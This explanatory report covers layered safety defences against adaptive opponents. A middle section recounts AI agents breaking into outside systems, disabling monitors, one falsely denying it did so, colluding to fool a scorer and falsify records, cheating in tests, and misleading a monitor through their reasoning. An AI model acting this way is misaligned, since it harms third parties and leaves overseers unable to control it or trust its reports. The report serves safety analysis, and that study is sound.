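Developers who can't trust one safety method can use several. Dung and Mai (2025) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether different methods would fail in the same conditions. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided.

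Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making an AI's aims or behaviour safe:

- Human feedback: people rate the AI's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
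- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined work.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter patterns inside the AI that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

The next table lists the conditions under which they judge that each method has a real chance of failing. It leaves out three cases they mark as unclear: whether debate would cost too much, and how Scientist AI would cope with extreme abilities and with collusion.

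| Condition | Methods that may fail |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| The AI starts pretending to be aligned early in its development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
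| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the AI misbehave generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models. But five of the seven conditions could make all three fail, so a developer who relied only on them would have no clearly reliable method if any of those five held. Scientist AI avoids most of the conditions, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept less capable models and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

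They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. But in five of the conditions only one of the two would still work, and if good behaviour carried over badly to new situations, neither would. Using both would therefore cover more conditions than using either alone, but one would seldom back up the other. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

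Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. For example, they list iterated amplification in their table as having no problems with pretence or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, which they consider promising layers because these work differently from the techniques they analyse.

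Methods that share a condition for failure can still fail separately. Suppose three methods fail only under a condition that arises 20% of the time, and each then fails half the time, independently of the others. Each method fails 10% of the time overall. Multiplying those overall rates, as if the failures were fully independent, gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail together. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, which is 25 times that estimate but a quarter of the risk with one method.

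The 20% may not be a fixed frequency, though. An AI could bring about two of the conditions in the table, pretence and collusion, and it would have the most reason to do so when they would defeat several methods at once. Dung and Mai's approach is a good way to find layers that share a weakness, but it can't show how often an opponent would exploit that weakness.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards, proves that extra layers can't bring the total risk below the chance of a problem that defeats every layer, such as a flaw in shared software. A leaked list of refuges is another such problem. *SAGE* therefore recommends layers with different suppliers, training data and ways of working.

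Using AI models from different suppliers may help less than developers hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and harder questions did not seem to explain the trend. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

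These studies measured unintentional mistakes, not deliberate attempts to deceive a monitor. They still show that a second model from a different supplier is a weaker check than one might expect, and the weakness seems to grow just as people depend more on AI to check AI.

### Can layers stop a superintelligence?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management. It reports progress since January 2025 in combining safety-trained models with filters and monitors, but says attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind applies it to misuse. Against misalignment, developers can add monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if training fails. This is sensible because these controls don't depend on the training having worked.

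Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think no such arrangement would hold against a superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. MIRI adds that the superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. If the defences stop each attack 99% of the time, independently, at least one of 100 attacks succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it launches them together, the first failure gives no warning of the rest. But attacks can share a weakness, just as defences can. If all 100 depend on the same hidden computers, finding those computers stops all the attacks.

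A common reply is that weaker AIs will make clumsy attempts first, and people will learn from them. Whether this happens depends on how high an AI's chance of success must be before it acts. If it acts as soon as it has a 10% chance, nine in ten first attempts will fail and serve as warnings, compared with one in ten if it waits for a 90% chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any warnings to be unclear and the response to be poor. They argue that NASA learned from the fatal Apollo 1 fire because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, whereas AI companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. They describe the reaction to the warnings seen by August 2025 as a collective shrug. Their pessimism is a reason to prepare for warnings rather than dismiss them, because engineers can use what a failed attack reveals to repair a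 defence even if the public takes no notice.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that nobody can rehearse the first encounter with an AI able to kill everyone, because every safe experiment uses an AI that can't. France built the Maginot Line using lessons from the First World War. Its commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, leaving time to move troops. In 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France had no second chance to apply the lesson.

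Paul Christiano, who thinks powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, agrees with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there may be no "fire alarm". He also accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky says he never denied this and claimed only that they won't learn enough.

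In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one participant imagines that 24 things change when AI becomes able to take over. Researchers notice signs of 12 in earlier systems and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. Even if they foresaw all 24 and each solution had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 24 worked would be only 29%. Another participant objects that a new setting doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The overall chance of success is also 29% only if every solution has to work. Layered defences are meant to remove that requirement, but they help only if a surprise that defeats one solution doesn't also defeat its backups.

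Defenders will also have AI. According to another comment in the same discussion, a takeover looks about a third as likely if AIs of roughly human ability exist for three years before much stronger ones, because people could use the earlier AIs for safety research and defence. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence. The defenders' AI might also have to obey laws that its opponent ignores, although it could work openly and with help from governments and companies. It could help substantially if the defenders have several years and can check its work, but it may help very little if the strongest systems arrive suddenly or if it is misaligned too.

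The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues more hopefully in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. A reviewer of the book in Lawfare considers its central claim unproven and says it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

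Sceptics also doubt that AI systems would form one coherent opponent. Systems from different companies may have conflicting aims, and even identical copies could compete if each wanted resources for itself. One AI might then expose another's plans. Yudkowsky replies that several superintelligences could bargain and divide the gains among themselves, with no reason to leave anything for people. They would need to make agreements they could trust, which people often fail to do even when both sides would benefit. His reply is therefore stronger for superintelligences than for the weaker systems that would come first. Even among weaker systems, rivalry protects people only if at least one rival gains more by exposing a plot than by joining it.

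## How AI systems have behaved towards their safeguards

In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, disabled monitoring or falsified records of their own work. The systems were agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using networks.

An agent that gets past a safeguard may be careless, failing to check whether an action is harmful or allowed. It may be over-persistent, working on a task after it should have stopped. Or it may be strategic, planning to deceive its overseers or disable their safeguards. A clear warning may stop a careless agent, and permission to give up may stop an over-persistent one. A strategic agent can use what it learns about a safeguard to defeat it, so it is the closest of the three to an adaptive adversary.

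### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill built by the same outside partner. The model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic uses in its public products.

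In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages in isolation. However, one system leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

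The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning, as it worked, that its surroundings were a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Its researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

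The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed what the model did. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier.

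This looks mostly like excessive persistence, helped by reasoning that favoured carrying on. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents. More worryingly, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

The other three models behaved differently:

| Model | What it did | What happened when researchers changed the situation |
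|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after losing its assigned target | With an approved way to give up, it always did so within four steps of losing the target |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero |
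| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally making its target unreachable | Not tested in this way |

Opus 4.7 was careless, since it knew the company was real but almost never considered whether it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault kept the exit command from working. A working exit command might well have prevented that incident.

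The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when researchers reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might never have stopped if its decisions were strongly correlated.

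### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its filters against hacking would have blocked all three, as would new monitors that watch for escapes from a test environment and intervene immediately. A tool that approves or refuses each action in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

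Another monitor reviews records after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the four, because it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor, also an AI model, to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

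The model's own judgement and the monitor failed for the same reason, so they were not independent layers. A strategic model could deliberately write misleading reasoning. Hiding all reasoning from the monitor would not fully solve this, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had noticed.

### A breach in Australia and two disabled monitors

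On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it turned to the portal, which suggests it was too persistent.

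The direct harm seems to have been small. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the agent read some non-public files, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information. He also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
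| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI's review came too late to prevent this breach, but it gave the agency a chance to repair the flaw.

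ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to do so. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor while moving a program, to match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

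Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine coding instructions permitted weakening them. OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is the hardest part to explain as over-persistence, though it might have been a mistake, since AI systems sometimes misreport their own work. Whatever the motive, the agents had enough access to weaken the system meant to monitor them, the same advantage that makes human insiders so dangerous.

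### Agents that planned together

A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, provides much stronger evidence of strategy. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

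The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to alter the records. About 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all on a small scale.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results. Hundreds of agents could learn from a single failed attempt, so the group could probe the safeguards with far fewer failures than if each agent had to learn alone.

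The agents' aim was still narrow: to get a passing score. But they planned to deceive whoever judged their work, and they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on other AI agents to read the material, so their counts are approximate.

Training may explain some of this. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of the eight ordinary models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in grading attacked it in 38% of runs. An AI that is rewarded for cheating in training may also become more willing to break into other systems, so developers have good reason to fix faulty training tasks.

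### How often models cheat

Controlled tests give a better idea than incidents do of how often models break rules. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models hacking exercises with explicit rules, 475 runs each. According to The Decoder, all five sometimes tried to cheat, with rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found that the models, when asked afterwards, did not consistently admit the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

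Even at the lowest rate, 7.8%, an agent would have a 56% chance of attempting to cheat at least once in ten runs, if the runs are independent.

Anthropic's newer models have improved. In a simulation based on the break-ins, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate staged tests in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These cases show that a model can behave this way, but are little evidence of how often it would.

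### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements become less reliable if models can tell a test from real work. The personal blog pytholic reports how well several older models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

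A strategic model with a score of 0.83 could still be dangerous, because it could choose to misbehave only when it was very confident that a task was real. Suppose its ratings of tests and of real tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, and it is cautious enough to misbehave in only one test in 10,000. It would still misbehave in about 0.9% of real tasks. Developers who ran 1,000 independent tests would have less than a 10% chance of catching it.

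With 54,000 tests, defenders would have a 99.5% chance. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Running so many tests helps defenders, though a model could respond by being even more cautious. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its results.

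Attempts to game a test can also fail. According to Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. In the samples where the model tried to work out what the test was for, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time, so its tactics did not help. A model that often guesses wrong may give itself away, but a more capable model would probably guess better.

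Developers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but this may be getting harder. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol, but that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A fall in visible scheming would be weaker evidence that the scheming had stopped if the model's reasoning had also become harder to monitor.

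In the Mythos 5 incident, the model mistook the real internet for a test. In Anthropic's later simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. So knowing that it is being tested can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated is still dangerous, because it may mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

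### How developers rate their own safeguards

Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. It had trained two versions of the model and given only one of them exercises in accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In James Reason's terms, an ordinary product decision had created a latent condition.

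Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic used such tools on the Mythos 5 incident. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, its internal activity showed signs that it was treating them as real. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, and the tools can produce unfounded explanations. They may still be valuable as an extra layer, because they might still work when a model's written reasoning is misleading.

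Anthropic expects testing to become harder as models improve, because they may recognise tests or evade monitors. It therefore now reviews records of nearly all its agents' internal work, in addition to checking models before release.

### Improvements and unnoticed cases

Some evidence supports a reasonable case for optimism. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and clear instructions usually stopped the models. Newer models also did better in most of its tests. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

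Monitoring has also worked as intended at least once. The AI blog thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. While only a limited group was using the model, under supervision, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The company paused access while it wrote new tests and strengthened the model and its safeguards, then restored access.

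The configuration error is probably not the only reason for the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, by the AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four break-ins. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until well after it was over, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

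In another case, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees had known about the episode for weeks.

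A company that reports no incidents may have safer models, or it may not have looked as hard. Careless agents are probably overrepresented among the known cases, because they make little effort to hide what they do. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found only the falsified records they could recognise as false, and a more skilful agent might have left none that they could recognise.

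## Designing layers for an opponent who adapts

Any layer that works by recognising signs of trouble will fail against an opponent skilful enough to hide them. Designers therefore have to assume that somebody has studied the defences, and look for layers that still work. Each way of doing this has a drawback, often that it makes the defence worse at another job.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects an airport terminal and a car park. A successful attack costs the defender 4 at the terminal and 1 at the car park, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. An attack fails wherever the guard is. If the guard is at the terminal with probability p, the attacker can expect 4(1 − p) from attacking the terminal and p from attacking the car park. The two are equal when

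4(1 − p) = p

which gives p = 0.8, and the attacker then expects 0.8 from either target. Any other value of p makes one of them more attractive.

| Guard's schedule | Attacker's best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the terminal | Car park | 1 |
| Terminal or car park on a coin toss | Terminal | 2 |
| Terminal with probability 0.8, drawn afresh each day | Either | 0.8 |
| Car park every Friday, terminal on the other four working days | Terminal on a Friday | 4 |

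The last two schedules put the guard at the terminal equally often, but the Friday rota leads to losses five times as large because the attacker can predict it.

This schedule guarantees that the defender loses 0.8 on average whichever target the attacker picks, regardless of what the attacker wants or has seen. The guarantee depends on the defender having valued the targets correctly. If the loss from a successful attack on the car park is actually 2, the defender loses an average of 1.6 there under the same schedule.

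Planning for the worst case is wasteful when there is no opponent. Suppose the danger is an accidental fire that is equally likely at either place, and the guard can put it out if present. Keeping the guard at the terminal gives an expected loss of 0.5 per fire, while the random schedule gives 0.8.

With only two targets, the best schedule always divides the guard's time in proportion to their values, which is why 80% matches the terminal's share of the total value. This rule fails with three or more targets of unequal value. With a second car park worth 1, the best schedule puts the guard at the terminal 78% of the time and at each car park 11%, for a loss of 0.89. A proportional schedule would leave the terminal unguarded a third of the time, for a loss of 1.33.

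Researchers call this kind of problem a Stackelberg security game. As Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) define it in *AI for Social Impact*, the defender first commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker then picks the target with the highest expected value. The defender chooses the probabilities with that response in mind. The model assumes that the attacker has observed these probabilities, and whether this is true can matter if the two sides value the targets differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether the assumption always fits.

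### Random patrols in Los Angeles and Boston

Police at Los Angeles airport used to schedule vehicle checkpoints much like the Friday rota. They kept a checkpoint on one road all day and worked through the roads in a fixed, repeating order. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program that solves a security game to produce random schedules for checkpoints and dog patrols, giving more cover to more important targets.

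The evidence that ARMOR works comes mostly from its developers. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, calculate that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the terminals better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. That result depends on their own model of the attacker. They also tested ARMOR's schedules on paid volunteers in a game where pirates guard treasure. The schedules did better than uniform random ones whether the players could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all.

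Results from the airport are harder to interpret. Perrault and colleagues report that police seized significantly more guns and drugs after adopting ARMOR, and that they kept using it for ten years. But a bigger budget also let the police run several checkpoints at once, which would have raised seizures under any schedule. Seizures are also an indirect measure of protection against attacks, since most people with a gun in the car are not planning to attack an airport. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody can count the attacks ARMOR deterred, and that switching it off on some days for comparison would be impractical and possibly unethical.

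The Coast Guard uses a similar system, PROTECT, to schedule harbour patrols. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, PROTECT eliminated the patterns in Boston's patrols and sent more patrols to high-value sites. Crews also reported more illicit activity without any extra boats, but they had received better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedule may not explain the whole increase.

Fare dodging on the Los Angeles metro allowed a better test because it happens all the time. Over 21 days in 2013, officers alternated between schedules from a security game and uniform random ones. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the trial as the largest field evaluation of security games up to then.

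| Per half-hour of patrol | Security game | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Fare dodgers caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16% | 16% |

Officers following the security game's schedule caught about 60% more people, but only because it put them on busier trains and in busier stations, where they checked about 60% more. Both schedules were random and passengers had little time to learn either, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the value of being unpredictable.

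### Opponents who learned the schedule

Two randomised trials measured that value, one against drunk drivers in India and the other against fish sellers in Chile. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston worked with police in Rajasthan. Some police stations always put their checkpoint on the road where they expected the most drunk drivers, others rotated it at random among the top three such roads, and a control group had no crackdown. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* gives the sample as 183 police stations.

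At night, rotating checkpoints cut accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, although they were on the best road for catching drunk drivers. They caught fewer drunk drivers as the police held more checks there, which did not happen with rotating checkpoints. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a single encounter with a checkpoint was enough to change what drivers expected on the most popular road.

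Rotating checkpoints isn't always best, however. If drivers learn slowly, police catch more of them by staying on their favourite road until they find out. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, the best one-off campaign put 35% of checkpoints on that road, close to an even split among the roads. If crackdowns were regular and drivers knew roughly what to expect, the best campaign lasted only 21 days and put 75% of checkpoints there.

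Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested different ways to enforce the ban. Inspectors visited markets on predictable or unpredictable days, and more or less often, while researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake. Predictable inspections lost their effect as sellers moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones, because sellers learned more from each visit about what inspectors overlooked. Many began hiding the fish and selling it on request.

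An inspection can therefore show the person being inspected how the defence works without their having to test it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that inspectors may do better by inspecting less than they could, even when visits are cheap. These trials are stronger evidence than anything from airports, but their subjects were drunk drivers and fish sellers, who learn by repeatedly breaking the law and seeing what happens. A terrorist who gets one attempt has to learn by watching, which may take longer.

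### What to keep secret

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals everything except the key. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys that were easy to change. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later put the assumption more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends the idea to security in general, arguing that because every secret can leak, a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

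ARMOR fits this well. Newspapers and television covered it, but Taylor and colleagues say that knowing about it does not make it less effective, because it is designed for attackers who already know the probabilities. The police need to hide only the day's draw. Suppose a corrupt colleague tells the attacker each morning where the guard in the two-target example will be. An attacker who has to strike that day can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice as much as before, and one who can wait until the more valuable target is unguarded gets 4. If the police find the leak, though, the next morning's draw is secret again, whereas a government cannot make a leaked list of refuges secret again.

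The details most worth hiding are those that are easy to change, such as today's patrol route, a password or an alarm setting. Designers should assume that an opponent will eventually learn the details that are hard to change, such as a building's layout, and make sure the defence still works once that happens.

Designers can assume that the enemy knows the design without publishing it. Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* finds that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, defenders cannot inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. Widely used software meets all three conditions, while a military base meets none.

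Secrecy protects less against an attacker who can keep probing. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model includes a variable for how much the attacker learns from each attack. A hidden sensor in a museum may work very well because a burglar who discovers it is usually arrested soon afterwards.

### Layers that don't fail together

Layers of different kinds are supposed to stop an opponent from beating them all in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini show that the benefit depends on the attack. Their example is the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. The service can keep running as long as one of them works.

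| Attack | What having 13 servers does |
|---|---|
| Destroying the buildings | Takes the attacker nearly 13 times the effort |
| Guessing a different strong password for each server | Takes 13 times the effort |
| Using a back door in software that all 13 run | Takes hardly any extra effort |
| Corrupting one server in a way that subverts the whole set | Gives the attacker 13 chances instead of one |

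In the last case, redundancy increases the risk. If each of 13 servers has an independent 2% chance of giving the attacker a way in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹³, or 23%.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making layers fail separately. Separation keeps the layers apart, for example by putting them in different buildings or having different teams develop them. Forced diversity makes them work differently, for example by using different software. With tailored diversity, designers choose each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, so they need to know each layer's weaknesses.

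If layers tend to miss the same attacks, as the AI safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked did, they protect less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. They can protect more than that if they cover each other's weaknesses.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, watch a network for break-ins. Each misses 10% of attacks that use stolen passwords and 50% of those that use software flaws. A third detector, C, misses 60% of the password attacks but 10% of the software attacks. Within each type of attack, the detectors' misses are independent. If the two types are equally common, A and B each miss 30% of all attacks and C misses 35%, so C looks like the worst of the three.

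| Detectors used | Both miss, types equally common | Both miss, attacker picks the type |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 13% | 25% |
| A and C | 5.5% | 6% |

C is still the better partner for A. Its advantage grows against an opponent, who would always choose software flaws against A and B but has no good option against A and C. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want evaluators to publish how well detectors perform against each type of attack, since an average depends on the mix of attacks, which the attackers control.

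Even layers that work differently give little protection if beating one helps an attacker beat the next. Two different encryption methods that use the same key are one example. Another is a monitor that an AI agent can edit with the permissions it needs for its ordinary work, as OpenAI found in October 2026. Running the monitor under an account that the agent can't reach may help more than adding a second monitor beside the first.

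### Limits that don't require recognising an attacker

Some layers do not have to tell an attacker from anyone else. A backup disconnected from the network is out of reach of every program on it. One bomb can't destroy two pumps in separate buildings, whoever planted it. Like air filters that remove any germ, these limits also work against new threats, but someone has to check that they are in place. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems after a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

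Keeping small stocks of dangerous material limits what a thief can take, but how to divide the stock depends on the material. Suppose a country has 10 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, a weapon would need most of it, and each store has a 1% chance of being robbed each year. With one store, the country has a 1% chance each year of losing enough for a bomb. With ten stores of 1 kilogram, the chance of at least one theft rises to 9.6%, but a thief who robs one store gets only 1 kilogram and would have to rob most of the others to have enough for a bomb.

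The same plan would be a serious mistake with a pathogen, because a thief can grow more of it from a single vial. Using ten stores would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 9.6%. A pathogen should be kept in as few places as possible, even though this makes each place a better target and gives scientists elsewhere less chance to study the pathogen.

### Repairs and alarms

Tests by people who don't answer to the site's managers can reveal weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but the weaknesses remain until someone fixes them. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding a particular weakness. If the defenders fix it a month after discovering it, the attacker has a 5% chance of finding it in that time. If they take three years, as the TSA did with some of the weaknesses its covert tests exposed, the chance is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. A test programme therefore needs deadlines,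 someone with the authority and money to meet them, and a second test by people who try to get round the repair, because repeating the original attack would show only that it no longer works.

Defenders can use an attacker's failed attempts to detect the attack. Suppose an intruder needs 30 tries to find a door that a stolen badge will open, and 200 honest employees a day swipe at a wrong door. Alerting guards to every failure would hide the intruder among 200 false alarms a day. Alerting them only when one badge fails at three different doors in a day would flag an intruder who tried all 30 doors that day, but almost no honest employees.

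An intruder who knows the rule can avoid the alarm by trying two doors a day for 15 days, but that gives the badge's owner two weeks to report it missing. Each day, the guards can also change the number of failures that triggers the alarm. This takes them very little effort, and the intruder can no longer know how many doors are safe to try.

### What these defences cost

The simplest cost is money. Taylor and colleagues note that searching every air passenger by hand and banning all luggage would probably make flights safer, but the extra staff, delays and lost business would make it unworkable. Randomising is cheaper because it rearranges existing guards. But it can't make up for having far too few guards, and staff may find irregular shifts harder to live with.

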